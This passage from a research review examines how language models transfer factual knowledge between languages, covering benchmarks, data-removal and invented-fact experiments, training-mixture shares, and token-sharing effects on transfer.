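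Transfer differed greatly between directions, which the averages don't show. In every model, transfer was weaker for Japanese and Chinese than among English, French and Spanish. The drop was moderate in the better models and much larger in the weaker ones. Transfer from English to Japanese was often lower than from Japanese to English. Qwen2.5-7B transferred facts into Chinese better than the other models did, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the greater amount of Chinese in its pretraining data.

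The facts are the same in every direction, so easier questions can't explain the difference between English and Japanese. Awkward translation could explain a little of it, because it would make transfer into Japanese look worse. Human raters gave the Japanese questions 4.67 out of 5 for preserving the meaning of the English but only 3.86 for fluency. The test is also small, with 395 original questions about 80 items.

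### Invented people

Invented facts give researchers the most control over what a model has seen. Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, created 400 people with Polish names, each with a year of birth, a year of death and a Polish city of residence. Their benchmark, CLKT_X, works in three steps:

1. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about all 400 people in English.
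2. The same fine-tuning includes questions and answers about 200 of them in a second language, so the model learns how such questions look in that language.
3. Researchers then ask about the other 200 people in the second language.

Fine-tuning continues until the model answers 90% of a set of validation questions correctly. No score in the second language reached 50%, whereas complete transfer would have produced scores of about 90%.

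| Asked in | Llama 1B (%) | Llama 3B (%) | Llama 8B (%) | Qwen 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 36.05 | 36.03 | 46.75 | 26.60 |
| Italian | 34.10 | 38.45 | 46.05 | 27.90 |
| Polish | 37.08 | 27.52 | 27.90 | 22.85 |
| Chinese | 24.90 | 18.32 | 26.55 | 16.15 |
| Japanese | 23.15 | 12.57 | 14.92 | 7.77 |

Qwen 8B scored only 16.15% in Chinese, which is surprising for a Chinese-made model, especially given Qwen's good transfer into Chinese in *LiveCLKTBench*. The reason seems to be that Qwen transfers facts learned in this way poorly into any language. It scored below Llama 8B in every language, and Chinese is not a particular weakness, since its Chinese score is 61% of its French score, compared with 57% for Llama. Qwen also gets no clear advantage from its Chinese training.

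The study's margins of error, about ±1 point, are too narrow because they were calculated as if all 6,000 test questions were independent. The questions cover only 600 facts, each worded ten ways. With 600 independent questions, the margin on Llama 8B's Chinese score would be about ±3.5 points. The 10-point difference from Qwen is still too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain some of the smaller differences in the table.

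Differences in script can't fully explain these results. The invented people keep their Polish names in every language, since such names often go untranslated, so a model asked in Chinese doesn't have to recognise a name in a new spelling. Transfer into Chinese and Japanese was still weaker than into French and Italian. Polish uses the Latin alphabet, yet Llama 8B did hardly better in Polish than in Chinese. Even in French it lost about half of what it had learned, whereas Bandarkar and colleagues found no significant loss between languages that share a script. Facts that a small model learns in a short round of fine-tuning may be tied more closely to the language they were taught in than facts that appear many times in a large model's pretraining data.

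Results were very different for questions about 400 real people. Llama 8B answered 52.25% of these correctly in English, and 94% of those answers were also correct in Chinese. The model may have seen these facts in both languages during training, so high agreement on well-known facts is weak evidence of transfer. The low scores on invented people show how much worse a model may do when it has seen a fact in only one language.

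Lasik and colleagues designed CLKT_X partly to correct an earlier benchmark, CLiKA, which also uses invented facts but trains models to translate the invented names too. Some of CLiKA's translations give two English names the same translation, or turn an invented place into a real one. Llama 8B translated none of the names correctly into Chinese. It scored 7.5% in Chinese and 7.0% in French on CLiKA, which mixes recall with name translation and so did not show the large difference between the two languages seen on CLKT_X.

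#### Does more training in the second language help?

The team compared Llama 8B with versions given continued pretraining in Polish, Japanese or Chinese before they learned about the invented people. Overall scores rose in Polish and Japanese and hardly changed in Chinese, but the results were less encouraging when split by type of answer.

| Asked in | All questions (%) | Years of birth and death (%) | Cities (%) |
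|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 27.90 → 42.42 | 18.27 → 32.38 | 47.15 → 62.55 |
| Japanese | 14.92 → 18.82 | 8.75 → 4.98 | 27.25 → 46.50 |
| Chinese | 26.55 → 25.95 | 18.38 → 13.73 | 42.90 → 50.40 |

In Japanese and Chinese, continued pretraining improved accuracy on cities but lowered it on years. Cities are easier to guess, because the invented people live in only 20 of them. The Polish gain is more convincing because it covers both types of answer, although the Polish version starts from Llama 3.1 and the comparison model is Llama 3. Continued pretraining also lowered accuracy on questions about the real people. The Chinese version's accuracy on those questions fell from 49.50% to 31.30% even when they were in Chinese, the language used for its continued pretraining.

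Alignment training had a larger effect on most of the models tested. The method, AFP, trains a model on translation pairs to make its internal representations of a sentence and its translation more similar, and those of unrelated sentences less similar. It also trains the model to follow instructions across languages.

| Model and direction | Before alignment (%) | After alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
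| Llama 1B, English to Chinese | 24.90 | 19.90 |
| Llama 1B, English to Polish | 37.08 | 35.22 |
| Llama 3B, English to Chinese | 18.32 | 31.42 |
| Llama 3B, English to Polish | 27.52 | 47.67 |
| Bielik 4.5B, Polish to Czech | 15.40 | 37.45 |

The smallest model got worse, but the other two improved greatly. Alignment added no information about the invented people, so the gains suggest that closer representations make a fact easier to reach from another language. However, Llama 3B's score on a Chinese test of logical inference, given without worked examples, fell from 50.50% to 43.85% after alignment.

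No model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters, so larger models may transfer invented facts better. The facts are also all of one kind, and a model might transfer a general explanation between languages more easily than a year of birth.

### Removing facts from the training text

The most direct way to test whether a model transferred a fact between languages is to leave that fact out of its training data in the second language. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this for English and Persian in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a model trained on English and continued pretraining it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. Before the Persian training, they removed Persian text about the subjects of 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton.

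The researchers made several versions of the Persian text. They removed only the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, here Einstein and Princeton, from one version, and every sentence that mentions Einstein from another. In a third, they replaced those sentences with neutral ones containing his name. They also made a control version by removing a similar amount of unrelated text. The models then chose between the true answer and four plausible wrong ones.

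| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian (%) | Accuracy in Persian on facts the model got right in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Complete | 46.6 | 59.7 |
| Unrelated sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.6 |
| Sentences with both parts of the fact removed | 40.0 | 48.9 |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4 | 39.9 |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced | 28.0 | 35.6 |

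Training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points over the English-only model. Removing every sentence that named the subjects reduced that gain to 6.4 points. Removing unrelated text made no difference, so the drop came from losing the facts rather than from training on less text. The model therefore learned most of the facts it could use in Persian from Persian text, even though its earlier English training text covered many of the same subjects.

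The remaining 6.4 points don't prove transfer by themselves, because Persian text about other subjects could make guessing easier. But some facts do seem to cross from English to Persian. The model trained without Persian text about the tested subjects scored 15.5 points higher in Persian on facts it got right in English than on facts it got wrong in English, compared with a difference of 3.4 points for the English-only model.

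The facts that transfer are mostly about subjects that English text mentions often. Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English data hardly transferred, while the transfer rate for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions was 46 to 51%. Facts about Persian subjects transferred least, since the typical Persian subject appeared only 284 times in the English data.

The choice of wrong answers affects accuracy. When the researchers drew them at random, the same model's Persian accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.4%. The model could, for example, match a Persian name with the only Iranian city on the list. Other multiple-choice tests of transfer may include some correct answers reached this way.

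The experiment may underestimate transfer in ordinary models, because deleting every sentence about Einstein also deletes his name in Persian script. The model then has to match an unfamiliar Persian spelling to a name it has seen only in English. Accuracy unexpectedly fell further when the name was put back in neutral sentences, perhaps because the inserted text was repetitive. The model is also very small by current standards, with 572 million parameters.

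### Which results show a real asymmetry?

Few of these studies can show a real asymmetry, in which the same fact transfers more easily from one language to another than in the reverse direction.

| Study | Directions tested | Same facts in both directions? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman and colleagues | All pairs of 12 languages | No |
| Hupkes and Bogoychev | Between English and 30 other languages | No |
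| Guo and colleagues | All pairs of 5 languages | Yes |
| Lasik and colleagues | English to 5 languages; Polish to Czech | One direction only |
| Oji and colleagues | English to Persian | One direction only |

Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score averaged 78.6% for Hindi facts asked in other languages but 59.6% for other languages' facts asked in Hindi. The Hindi facts may be easier to find in other languages, since a topic without an English Wikipedia article can still appear in India's large English-language press. Hindi was also an exception among the languages with reasonable scores in *MultiLoKo*, because models answered its local questions better in English than in Hindi.

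Bandarkar et al. analyzed many language directions together, but their "same script" term has the same value from Chinese to English as from English to Chinese. The 13-point loss is therefore an average over both directions, and the loss could be much larger in one than in the other. Studies by Lasik et al. and Oji et al. show that much of what a model learns in English fails to reach other languages, but not whether facts taught in Chinese or Persian would reach English any better.

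*LiveCLKTBench* is therefore the best evidence. Zhang, Liao and Feng also report, in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, that cultural knowledge transfers asymmetrically during continued pretraining.

Even when the facts are the same, transfer may differ between directions because the model reads one language better, rather than because of how it stores the facts. Suppose a model can reach every fact from either language but misreads 20% of Japanese questions and 5% of English ones. Facts taught in English would then have a transfer score of about 80% in Japanese, and facts taught in Japanese about 95% in English. The dominant-language account predicts this kind of asymmetry for an English-dominant model, because the model is weaker in Japanese whichever language it learned the fact in. Researchers could remove the effect of reading skill by asking every question in Japanese and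 comparing accuracy on facts taught in Japanese with accuracy on the same facts taught in English.

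## How far does the training data explain the gap?

Training data explains a good part of the gap, but the amount of text in a language matters less than one might expect. *MUBENCH* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two small models, one trained on 250 billion tokens of Chinese and the other on 50 billion. The second scored only 0.4 points lower in Chinese on average, though it scored nearly four points lower on questions that test recall of facts. Other experiments have raised Chinese scores by choosing better text or text on more relevant subjects, without adding any Chinese text.

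### What the explanation predicts

More and better text in a language should make a model more skilled in that language and give it more chances to learn facts in it. Text in other languages also supplies facts, but only part of that knowledge transfers. A simple formula combines the two sources:

Effective mentions of a fact in one language = mentions in that language + t × mentions in the other language

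Here t runs from 0 (no transfer) to 1 (complete transfer). Suppose a model's training text is 90% English and 10% Chinese, and t is 0.3.

| Invented example | Mentions in English | Mentions in Chinese | Effective mentions in English | Effective mentions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about chemistry | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,300 | 3,700 |
| A rule of Chinese inheritance law | 200 | 2,000 | 800 | 2,060 |

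If training data explains the gap, the same model would answer chemistry questions more accurately in English and questions about Chinese inheritance law more accurately in Chinese. This explanation is compatible with both main accounts of the gap, because it predicts that models are most accurate in their dominant language on general subjects and in the local language on local ones.

Researchers can test whether training data explains the gap by changing the data. If it does, raising the share of Chinese text should raise scores in Chinese, by a lot if the share starts near zero and by much less if the model already performs well in Chinese. Better Chinese text should help even if its share stays the same, and text about China should help most on questions about China. The gap between two languages should disappear if the model is trained on equal amounts of equally good text in each, covering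 the same subjects.

A language with a tiny share of a large modern training set may still have more text than it had in an older, more balanced one. For example, 1% of 15 trillion tokens is 150 billion, three times as much text as 10% of 500 billion.

### What developers disclose

Few developers publish the figures needed to test these predictions on commercial models. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) points out that technical reports often describe how a team built its training data without giving detailed statistics, and names Meta's Llama 2 as one of the few exceptions.

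The newest published training mixture is for *ModernELECTRA* (2026), a small encoder (a model that classifies and compares texts but does not write them). *ATLAS* (2025), a study of how multilingual models scale, reports that 8% of Llama 3's training data is non-English. The oldest figures, from *MindLLM* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), are now only of historical interest.

| Model | Year | Published mixture |
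|---|---|---|
| ModernELECTRA | 2026 | English 47.5% in the first stage of training, then 39.7%, then 29.8% |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 8% of tokens not English |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 687.5 parts English to 1 part Chinese |
| MindLLM-3B | 2023 | 1.3 parts English to 1 part Chinese |
| Bloom | 2022 | 1.85 parts English to 1 part Chinese |

The table includes no current chat model and no major Chinese-made one. For Alibaba's Qwen models, *P-MMEVAL* gives only a ranking of languages, with English first and Chinese second.

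The proportions of languages in a developer's training mixture can also differ from those in the text it has available. The MindLLM team, at the Beijing Institute of Technology, had prepared about 433 billion tokens of Chinese and 245 billion of English, yet trained its larger model on slightly more English than Chinese. ModernELECTRA's developers gave each non-English language a share proportional to the square root of its available text, so a language with 100 times as much text gets only 10 times the share. Russian had the largest of these shares, at 4.7% of the first training stage, and Yiddish had the smallest, at 0.05%.

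*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* also tries to estimate the undisclosed language shares of training data, by having each open model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counting the languages. By this measure, English makes up a much larger share of the models' training data than of Common Crawl, where Han and colleagues put English at 42.6% of tokens and Chinese at 6.3%. The method assumes that models generate each language about as often as it appears in their training data. The team compared its estimates with Llama 2's published shares, but few other models can be checked this way.

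### Do scores follow the amount of text on the web?

When researchers don't know each language's real share of the training data, they often use web text as a substitute. In *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, Guo and Sasano counted Common Crawl pages in 37 languages and compared the logarithm of each count with the scores of six open models. On a translated exam, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.82, depending on the model. Squaring these correlations shows that the amount of web text accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of the variation in scores between languages. *The Masked Advantage* similarly reports that the size of English's advantage over another language correlates with that language's resources (r = 0.84).

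Grammatical distance from English predicted scores about as well, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.78. The pattern held even for the three Qwen3 models, although they come from China. English may be central to their training too, or the exam may lose more in translation into languages unlike English. Guo and Sasano also combined the two measures:

Combined score = α × 10 × (1 − distance from English) + (1 − α) × log of page count

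This combination raised the correlations on the exam to between 0.65 and 0.87. However, the weight α was the one that best fitted the same scores, so the combination could not do worse than the better of its two parts. These correlations cannot show that adding text would raise a score, because languages with more text online may also have better text, better tokenization and more careful test translations.

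Comparing models on the same translated questions removes some of these problems. Han and colleagues translated the *MUBENCH* tests from English. Averaged over all the tests, Qwen2.5-72B scored 62% in both English and Chinese, while Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 59% in English and 55% in Chinese, and GPT-4o scored 78% and 73%. All three were tested on the same Chinese translations, so translation errors alone are unlikely to explain why only Qwen shows no gap. A likely reason is that Qwen was trained on more Chinese text, though the developers' methods differ in many other ways.

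Sailor2-8B's developers built it by giving Qwen2.5-7B further training in Southeast Asian languages. Accuracy rose from 43% to 51% in Tagalog, one of the languages they targeted, but fell from 56% to 51% in Chinese and from 52% to 47% in French. One would expect these changes if the training text were responsible.

### Cutting the Chinese text by four-fifths

Han and colleagues provide the most direct test of how each language's share of the training data affects accuracy in Chinese and English. They trained six models from scratch, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text per model. Three were trained on equal amounts of English and Chinese, and three on nine parts English to one part Chinese. The table shows the two models trained without added translations.

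| Test | English, equal shares (%) | English, 9:1 (%) | Chinese, equal shares (%) | Chinese, 9:1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts (BMLAMA) | 67.79 | 69.95 | 50.78 | 46.86 |
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 55.46 | 60.07 | 45.99 | 45.71 |
| Ending a story (StoryCloze) | 74.15 | 77.55 | 68.34 | 70.43 |
| Resolving a pronoun (WinoGrande) | 54.66 | 57.21 | 53.09 | 53.59 |
| Average | 63.02 | 66.20 | 54.55 | 54.15 |

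The average language gap grew from 8.5 points to 12.0 when Chinese fell to a tenth of the training text. Nearly all of the increase came from better English scores rather than worse Chinese ones. The small rises in Chinese scores on the story and pronoun tests could easily be due to chance, since each test has only about 1,300 questions.

The drop in factual recall is more reliable because that test has about 6,000 questions per language. It suggests that factual recall depends more on the amount of text than general language skill does. A model may be able to learn Chinese grammar from 50 billion tokens, but a fact mentioned five times in the larger Chinese collection might appear only once in the smaller one.

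When Chinese and English had equal shares of the training data, English still led, by 17 points on the factual test. Han and colleagues attribute this to the greater amount of English text in the world. That cannot be the direct cause, because these models were trained on as many tokens of Chinese as of English. A larger supply of English could matter indirectly if the English pages that remained after cleaning were better. The tests are another possible cause, since all the questions were first written in English. Human raters gave the Chinese translations 4.36 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, compared with 4.99 for the French ones.

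The same number of tokens can hold different amounts of content in different languages, because tokenizers divide each language's text differently. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026), which trains small models on mixtures of English, Dutch and Chinese, adjusts its token counts for the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content.

#### Adding translations

In the other four models, Han and colleagues replaced 10 or 40 billion tokens of ordinary text with English text and its machine translation into Chinese. The total stayed at 500 billion tokens. These are the averages over the same four tests:

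| Parallel text | English, equal shares (%) | Chinese, equal shares (%) | English, 9:1 (%) | Chinese, 9:1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.02 | 54.55 | 66.20 | 54.15 |
| 10 billion tokens | 64.49 | 56.99 | 66.52 | 56.41 |
| 40 billion tokens | 64.42 | 57.75 | 66.28 | 57.85 |

With 40 billion tokens of parallel text, the model trained mostly on English did as well in Chinese as the balanced one. Its score for recalling facts in Chinese rose by 9.6 points, from 46.86% to 56.42%. Five times as much ordinary Chinese text had added only 3.9 points. In the formula, parallel text may raise t as well as adding mentions. However, the tests probably favour parallel text, because questions translated from English resemble training text translated from English.

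### When a small share benefits from a large one

Chinese may have lost so little at a tenth of the text partly because the extra English made up for some of the missing Chinese. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024), by Schäfer and colleagues, studied this kind of benefit with "cloned" languages, which are copies of English that share no tokens. A model must learn each copy as if it were a new language, even though the grammar and content are identical.

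When one copy made up 90% of the text and another 10%, the smaller copy's text was worth about 2.08 times as much as it would have been on its own. When one copy made up half of the text and nine others shared the rest, the figure for the small copies was 3.56. More equal shares made the model's internal representations of the copies less alike, so separate tokens alone can be a barrier even if the data are otherwise the same.

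The smaller language benefits from the other's dominance, although a simple theory based on each language's share of the training data would predict the opposite. Chinese should benefit less than a perfect copy of English does, because it differs from English in far more than its tokens.

Multilingual scaling laws are meant to predict such effects for real languages. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from the model's size and the amount of training data. *ATLAS* measured how much training on each of 38 languages helps or harms each of the others. It also models the "curse of multilinguality", in which adding languages makes a model worse at each one because its capacity is limited. From this it estimates how much larger the model and its training data must be to compensate.

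*ShapleyLaw* (2026) predicts loss for mixtures of ten languages, using the Shapley value from game theory. A language's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it to the mixture, taken over every order in which the languages could be added. A language that helps only when a closely related one is absent therefore has a low value. Such laws are useful for choosing a mixture, but loss is an imperfect measure of the language gap. In the *MUBENCH* experiment, Chinese recall of facts fell while other Chinese scores hardly changed, and a single loss figure might not show that difference.

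### Better text in the same amount

In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues at Apple (2025) held the amount of training constant and varied the text. They trained each model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 210 billion tokens, which they split equally between the two languages for bilingual models.

Much of the study measures a different gap, the one between a bilingual model and a model trained on a single language. With ordinary web text, a bilingual English–French model scored 2.8 points lower in English than an English-only model. With high-quality text in both languages, the difference was no more than about a point. When training was much shorter, the difference was 2 to 2.5 points, so bilingual models seem to need more training to catch up.

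Training on good text that covered much the same subjects in both languages did not remove the gap between them. One bilingual model was trained on English educational web pages and a machine translation of those pages into French. On six tests of commonsense and science, it scored 61.85% in English and 54.15% in French. A model trained only on the French translation scored 54.28% in French, so competition from English does not explain the gap. Flaws in the translated training text or the translated tests could explain it.

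For Chinese, Seto and colleagues took text from FineWeb2, a public web collection, and kept the tenth that a classifier rated highest. The classifier was trained to recognise good text using only English examples. All the bilingual models were trained on the same English text.

| Chinese training text | Chinese-only model, in Chinese (%) | Bilingual model, in Chinese (%) | Bilingual model, in English (%) |
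|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 51.36 | 51.50 | 58.06 |
| Best tenth | 53.14 | 53.97 | 58.67 |

Filtering reduced the available Chinese text from about 282 billion tokens to 30 billion, so the model trained on the same pages several times. Its Chinese scores still rose by 2.5 points, and the gap between English and Chinese narrowed from 6.6 points to 4.7. Because only the Chinese text changed, this is good causal evidence that data quality contributes to the gap, at least in small models.

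### Does English text make a model worse at Chinese?

Seto and colleagues' bilingual models did at least as well in Chinese as the Chinese-only ones, despite having only half as much training in Chinese. Adding French and German to the filtered mixture did not lower accuracy in Chinese either. A four-language model with the same amount of training per language scored 54.31%.

In *Curse of bilinguality*, Zhou and Matusevych (2025) found more harm than benefit. They gave two sets of Chinese linguistic tests to four Chinese-only models and four English–Chinese ones. The Chinese-only models were consistently better on 12 of the 55 tasks, the bilingual models on 4, and neither group on the other 39. If "consistently" means that every model in one group beat every model in the other, chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one such task in each direction. However, the tasks are not independent,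 because the same eight models took all of them.

The two studies may disagree because they tested different things. Seto and colleagues used science and commonsense questions translated from English, which English training text should help with. Zhou and Matusevych tested knowledge of the Chinese language, where English patterns are more likely to interfere. Differences in size or training among their eight models could also contribute, unless the models were otherwise alike. Even if Zhou and Matusevych's result is correct, it shows harm on only about a fifth of the tasks, which is too limited to explain large drops on ordinary questions in Chinese.

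### Text about the right subject

What the training text covers can matter more than its language. In another experiment, Seto and colleagues tested models on the Chinese exam questions in CMMLU. One model had trained on educational pages from Chinese websites, half in the original Chinese and half translated into English. Another had trained entirely in Chinese, but on translations of English educational pages.

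The first model did better, even though half of its training text was in English. It scored only about a point lower than a model trained on the Chinese pages entirely in Chinese. The translated English pages probably cover fewer of the subjects in Chinese exams, and translation cannot supply the missing facts. A developer could therefore raise the Chinese share of the training data by translating English text and still have a model with little information about China.

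In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University studied how coverage affects the direction of transfer. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, after removing everything with non-Latin characters. They then continued training copies of it in Korean, Chinese, Tibetan or Mongolian, using about 0.75 billion tokens per language.

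The team ran two versions of the extra training for each language. One placed some sentences next to their English translations, which could help the model connect the two languages. The other kept the same sentences and translations apart. The team then tested models trained on each version with questions about the culture of the language's speakers, such as how often the Tibetan calendar adds a leap month. Higher accuracy after training with the paired sentences indicates that knowledge had transferred between the languages.

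Knowledge transferred in both directions between English and Korean and between English and Chinese. Between English and Tibetan, and between English and Mongolian, it transferred mainly into English. The team attributes this to facts transferring more easily out of the language in which they appear more often. Facts about Tibetan culture appeared about 62 times as often per document in the Tibetan text as in the English text, and facts about Mongol culture in China appeared about 24 times as often in the Mongolian text. Facts about Han Chinese culture appeared about equally often in English and Chinese.

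Individual facts followed the same pattern. Facts that transferred from English appeared an average of 9.0 times in the English text, compared with 4.2 for all the facts tested. Facts that transferred into English appeared an average of 4.7 times in the other language's text, compared with 2.2.

The bridges are causal evidence of transfer because the two versions contained the same sentences. The role of frequency is less certain, since the team measured it but did not vary it, and frequent facts may also be simpler or easier to guess. Accuracy in the four non-English languages was also low, between about 23% and 40%, with many scores close to chance. Each culture had fewer than 600 questions.

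Oji and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that coverage matters, because they deleted the facts themselves from the Persian text.

### What language share cannot explain

The main experiments that change the training text use small models, with at most 2.7 billion parameters. They show that the text's quantity, quality and coverage can each affect the gap, but not how much each contributes in leading models trained on far more text. For leading models, the evidence is mostly correlations with web text or comparisons between developers.

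A language's share of the training data can't explain some findings, whatever the size of that share. For example, DeepSeek-V3 comprehends Italian better than Chinese, which may come from the kind of transfer between languages that *ATLAS* measures. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) likewise concludes that ability in a language does not depend only on the amount of data.

Topic coverage in each language also explains the home-language effect better than the language's share of the training data does. A training set can contain several times as much English as Chinese and still mention a Chinese inheritance rule less often in English. This may be why the Chinese-made models in *The Masked Advantage* stood out mainly on questions about China. Any extra Chinese text in their training seems to have improved their knowledge of China more than their general skill in Chinese.

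Even complete figures for every training mixture would show only how often a fact appears in each language, for example 2,000 times in Chinese and 200 times in English. They would not explain why a model that has read the Chinese text cannot always use the fact in English.

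## Why does knowledge stay with the language it was learned in?

A fact can fail to transfer between languages at two points. During training, the model may tie the fact to the tokens of the language it appeared in, which makes it hard to reach through another language's tokens. Later, when the model answers a question, Chinese wording may trigger different internal processing from English wording and fail to retrieve a fact the model has stored. The evidence about training is clearer. In small bilingual models trained from scratch, a mention of a fact in the other language was worth only about 1 to 6% as much as a mention in the language of the question. Researchers still disagree about what happens inside a model as it answers, partly because their methods give different results for the same model.

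### Invented facts in the pretraining text

Most studies of transfer test finished models, so they can't show when in training the barrier between languages arises. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, pretrained their own models and mixed 2,048 invented facts into the text, for example that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks.

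For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short documents per language that state or imply the fact, such as advertisements and forum replies. Another five multiple-choice questions per language, all absent from the training text, test whether the trained model has learned the fact. The invented names are spelled differently in each script, so the English and Arabic forms of "Arqous" share no tokens.

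The team divided the facts into 16 groups of 128, one for each combination of how often a fact appeared in the two languages, which was about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each. Half of each model's training text was English and half was Arabic or Russian. The smaller models had 360 million parameters and trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 140 billion tokens.

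### How much is a mention in another language worth?

Gaber and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results, where A is the language of the test questions and B is the other language:

Accuracy in A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each language. β_A is the accuracy gained from each mention in the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from each mention in the other language. The score compares the two gains:

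Score = 100 × β_B / β_A

At 100%, a mention in the other language is as useful as one in the language of the question. At 0%, it is useless.

For the small English–Arabic model, tested in English, the fitted formula was:

Accuracy in English = 0.489 + 0.00049 × (English mentions) + 0.00000312 × (Arabic mentions)

The formula predicts 48.9% accuracy for a fact that never appeared. After 1,000 English mentions, the prediction rises to 97.9%, but after 1,000 Arabic mentions it is only 49.2%. The score is 100 × 0.00000312 / 0.00049, or 0.64%. (Guessing gives 25%, so the formula clearly overestimates accuracy on unseen facts. Real accuracy climbs quickly over the first few hundred mentions and then levels off, which a straight line can't follow.)

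Averaged over both directions, the transfer score was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. The larger, 7-billion-parameter English–Arabic model scored 5.9%. All three scores are far from complete transfer, but they are too imprecise to rank. The 95% interval around the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so it is unclear whether the larger model shared more knowledge between its languages.

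Two common remedies made little difference. Randomly replacing words in the training text with their translations gave a score of at most 2.2%, and training the model to represent a passage and its translation similarly internally gave 2.5%.

### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, and any of these differences might keep a model from using a fact in one language that it learned in the other. Gaber and colleagues removed all of them at once by training models on two copies of English that share no tokens, like the cloned languages in Schäfer and colleagues' experiments. Each token has a twin in the other copy, but the model initially treats "celery" and its twin as unrelated symbols.

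The score was −2.6%, and −1.5% in the larger model. Both are effectively zero, because small negative values come from noise. The score was −0.1% even when both copies contained the same documents, apart from the invented facts. Separate tokens are therefore enough to keep facts apart, without any difference in grammar, culture or text quality.

The team then made the copies partly overlap by tying part of each token's embedding to its twin's. An embedding is the list of numbers a model looks up for each token it reads. A token and its twin always share the numbers in the tied part.

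| Share of each embedding tied | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | −2.6 |
| 20% | 8.6 |
| 50% | 82.7 |
| 90% | 95.8 |
| 99.9% | 99.0 |

Most of the improvement came between 20% and 50%, so a small overlap helps little. In another version, each token and its twin started with identical embeddings that could then change freely. This version scored 78.6%, well below the result for almost complete tying, which suggests that ordinary training makes the embeddings of matching tokens diverge.

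Models may share general patterns of language more easily than individual facts. The English–Arabic model predicted English text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, even though it shared almost no facts between the two languages. This could reconcile its results with those of Schäfer and colleagues, who found that a small copy of English benefited from a large one. They measured how well models predict text, not whether they recall a particular fact.

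Gaber and colleagues also always used equal shares of each language, unlike models trained mostly on English. Schäfer and colleagues found that equal shares made a model's representations of the copies less alike, so models trained mostly on English might share more across languages than these experiments suggest.

### Writing Arabic with English tokens

If separate tokens are the barrier, giving two real languages the same tokens should help. Gaber and colleagues did this with word-wise translation, which uses a reversible dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one while keeping Arabic word order and grammar. One sentence becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The dictionary covers 99.7% of the words in the text, and a letter-by-letter conversion handles the rest. A program can convert the model's output back into ordinary Arabic, so users never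 see the converted text.

| Languages | Model size | Ordinary tokens, score (%) | Word-wise translation, score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9 | 12.6 |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9 | 23.3 |

The improvement depends on matching words by meaning. When the team shuffled the dictionary, so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English one, the score fell to 3.0%. Simply spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3%. A shared script may therefore help mainly when languages also share recognisable words, as French and Spanish do. Chinese written in Latin letters would share few such words with English.

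The size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction. Gaber and colleagues also tried a curve that levels off, and it fitted the data better than a straight line. On that curve, the score for the small English–Arabic model rises only from 0.15% to 0.49%. The straight-line estimate makes 1,000 mentions in one language worth about 126 in the other, while the curve makes them worth about five. The team prefers the straight line because its two gains are easier to separate. The main results rank in mostly the same order either way, and nearly complete tying still scores 87.7% on the curve.

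Word-wise translation also has practical drawbacks. The converted Arabic needs about 30% more tokens than ordinary Arabic, and someone has to choose the output language in advance because the model can't distinguish its English from its converted Arabic. Even on the more favourable estimate, a mention in one language still loses most of its value in the other, so separate tokens explain only part of the barrier between real languages.

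### What this means for the share of training data

The score directly measures t, the transfer rate in the formula for effective mentions. In the earlier invented example, a chemistry fact appeared 9,000 times in English and 1,000 times in Chinese. With t at 0.3, the fact has 3,700 effective mentions in Chinese. With t at 0.059, the highest score Gaber and colleagues found for ordinary tokens, it has 1,000 + 0.059 × 9,000 = 1,531, nearly two-thirds of which come from Chinese text.

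This supports the idea that a model learns facts about China in Chinese mainly from Chinese text. It also exposes a weakness in explanations based only on each language's share of the training text, because the two copies of English had equal shares and, in one version, identical documents, yet the model transferred no facts between them. More Chinese text would give a model more chances to learn each fact in Chinese, but it wouldn't necessarily connect that knowledge with what the model knows in English.

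Even if each mention in another language adds little, many facts about famous subjects can still transfer because those subjects are mentioned so often. If an English mention is worth 1% of a Persian one, 100,000 English mentions are worth 1,000 Persian ones. That may be why Oji and colleagues found that facts about subjects with over 100,000 English mentions often transferred to Persian, while facts about subjects with under 1,000 hardly did.

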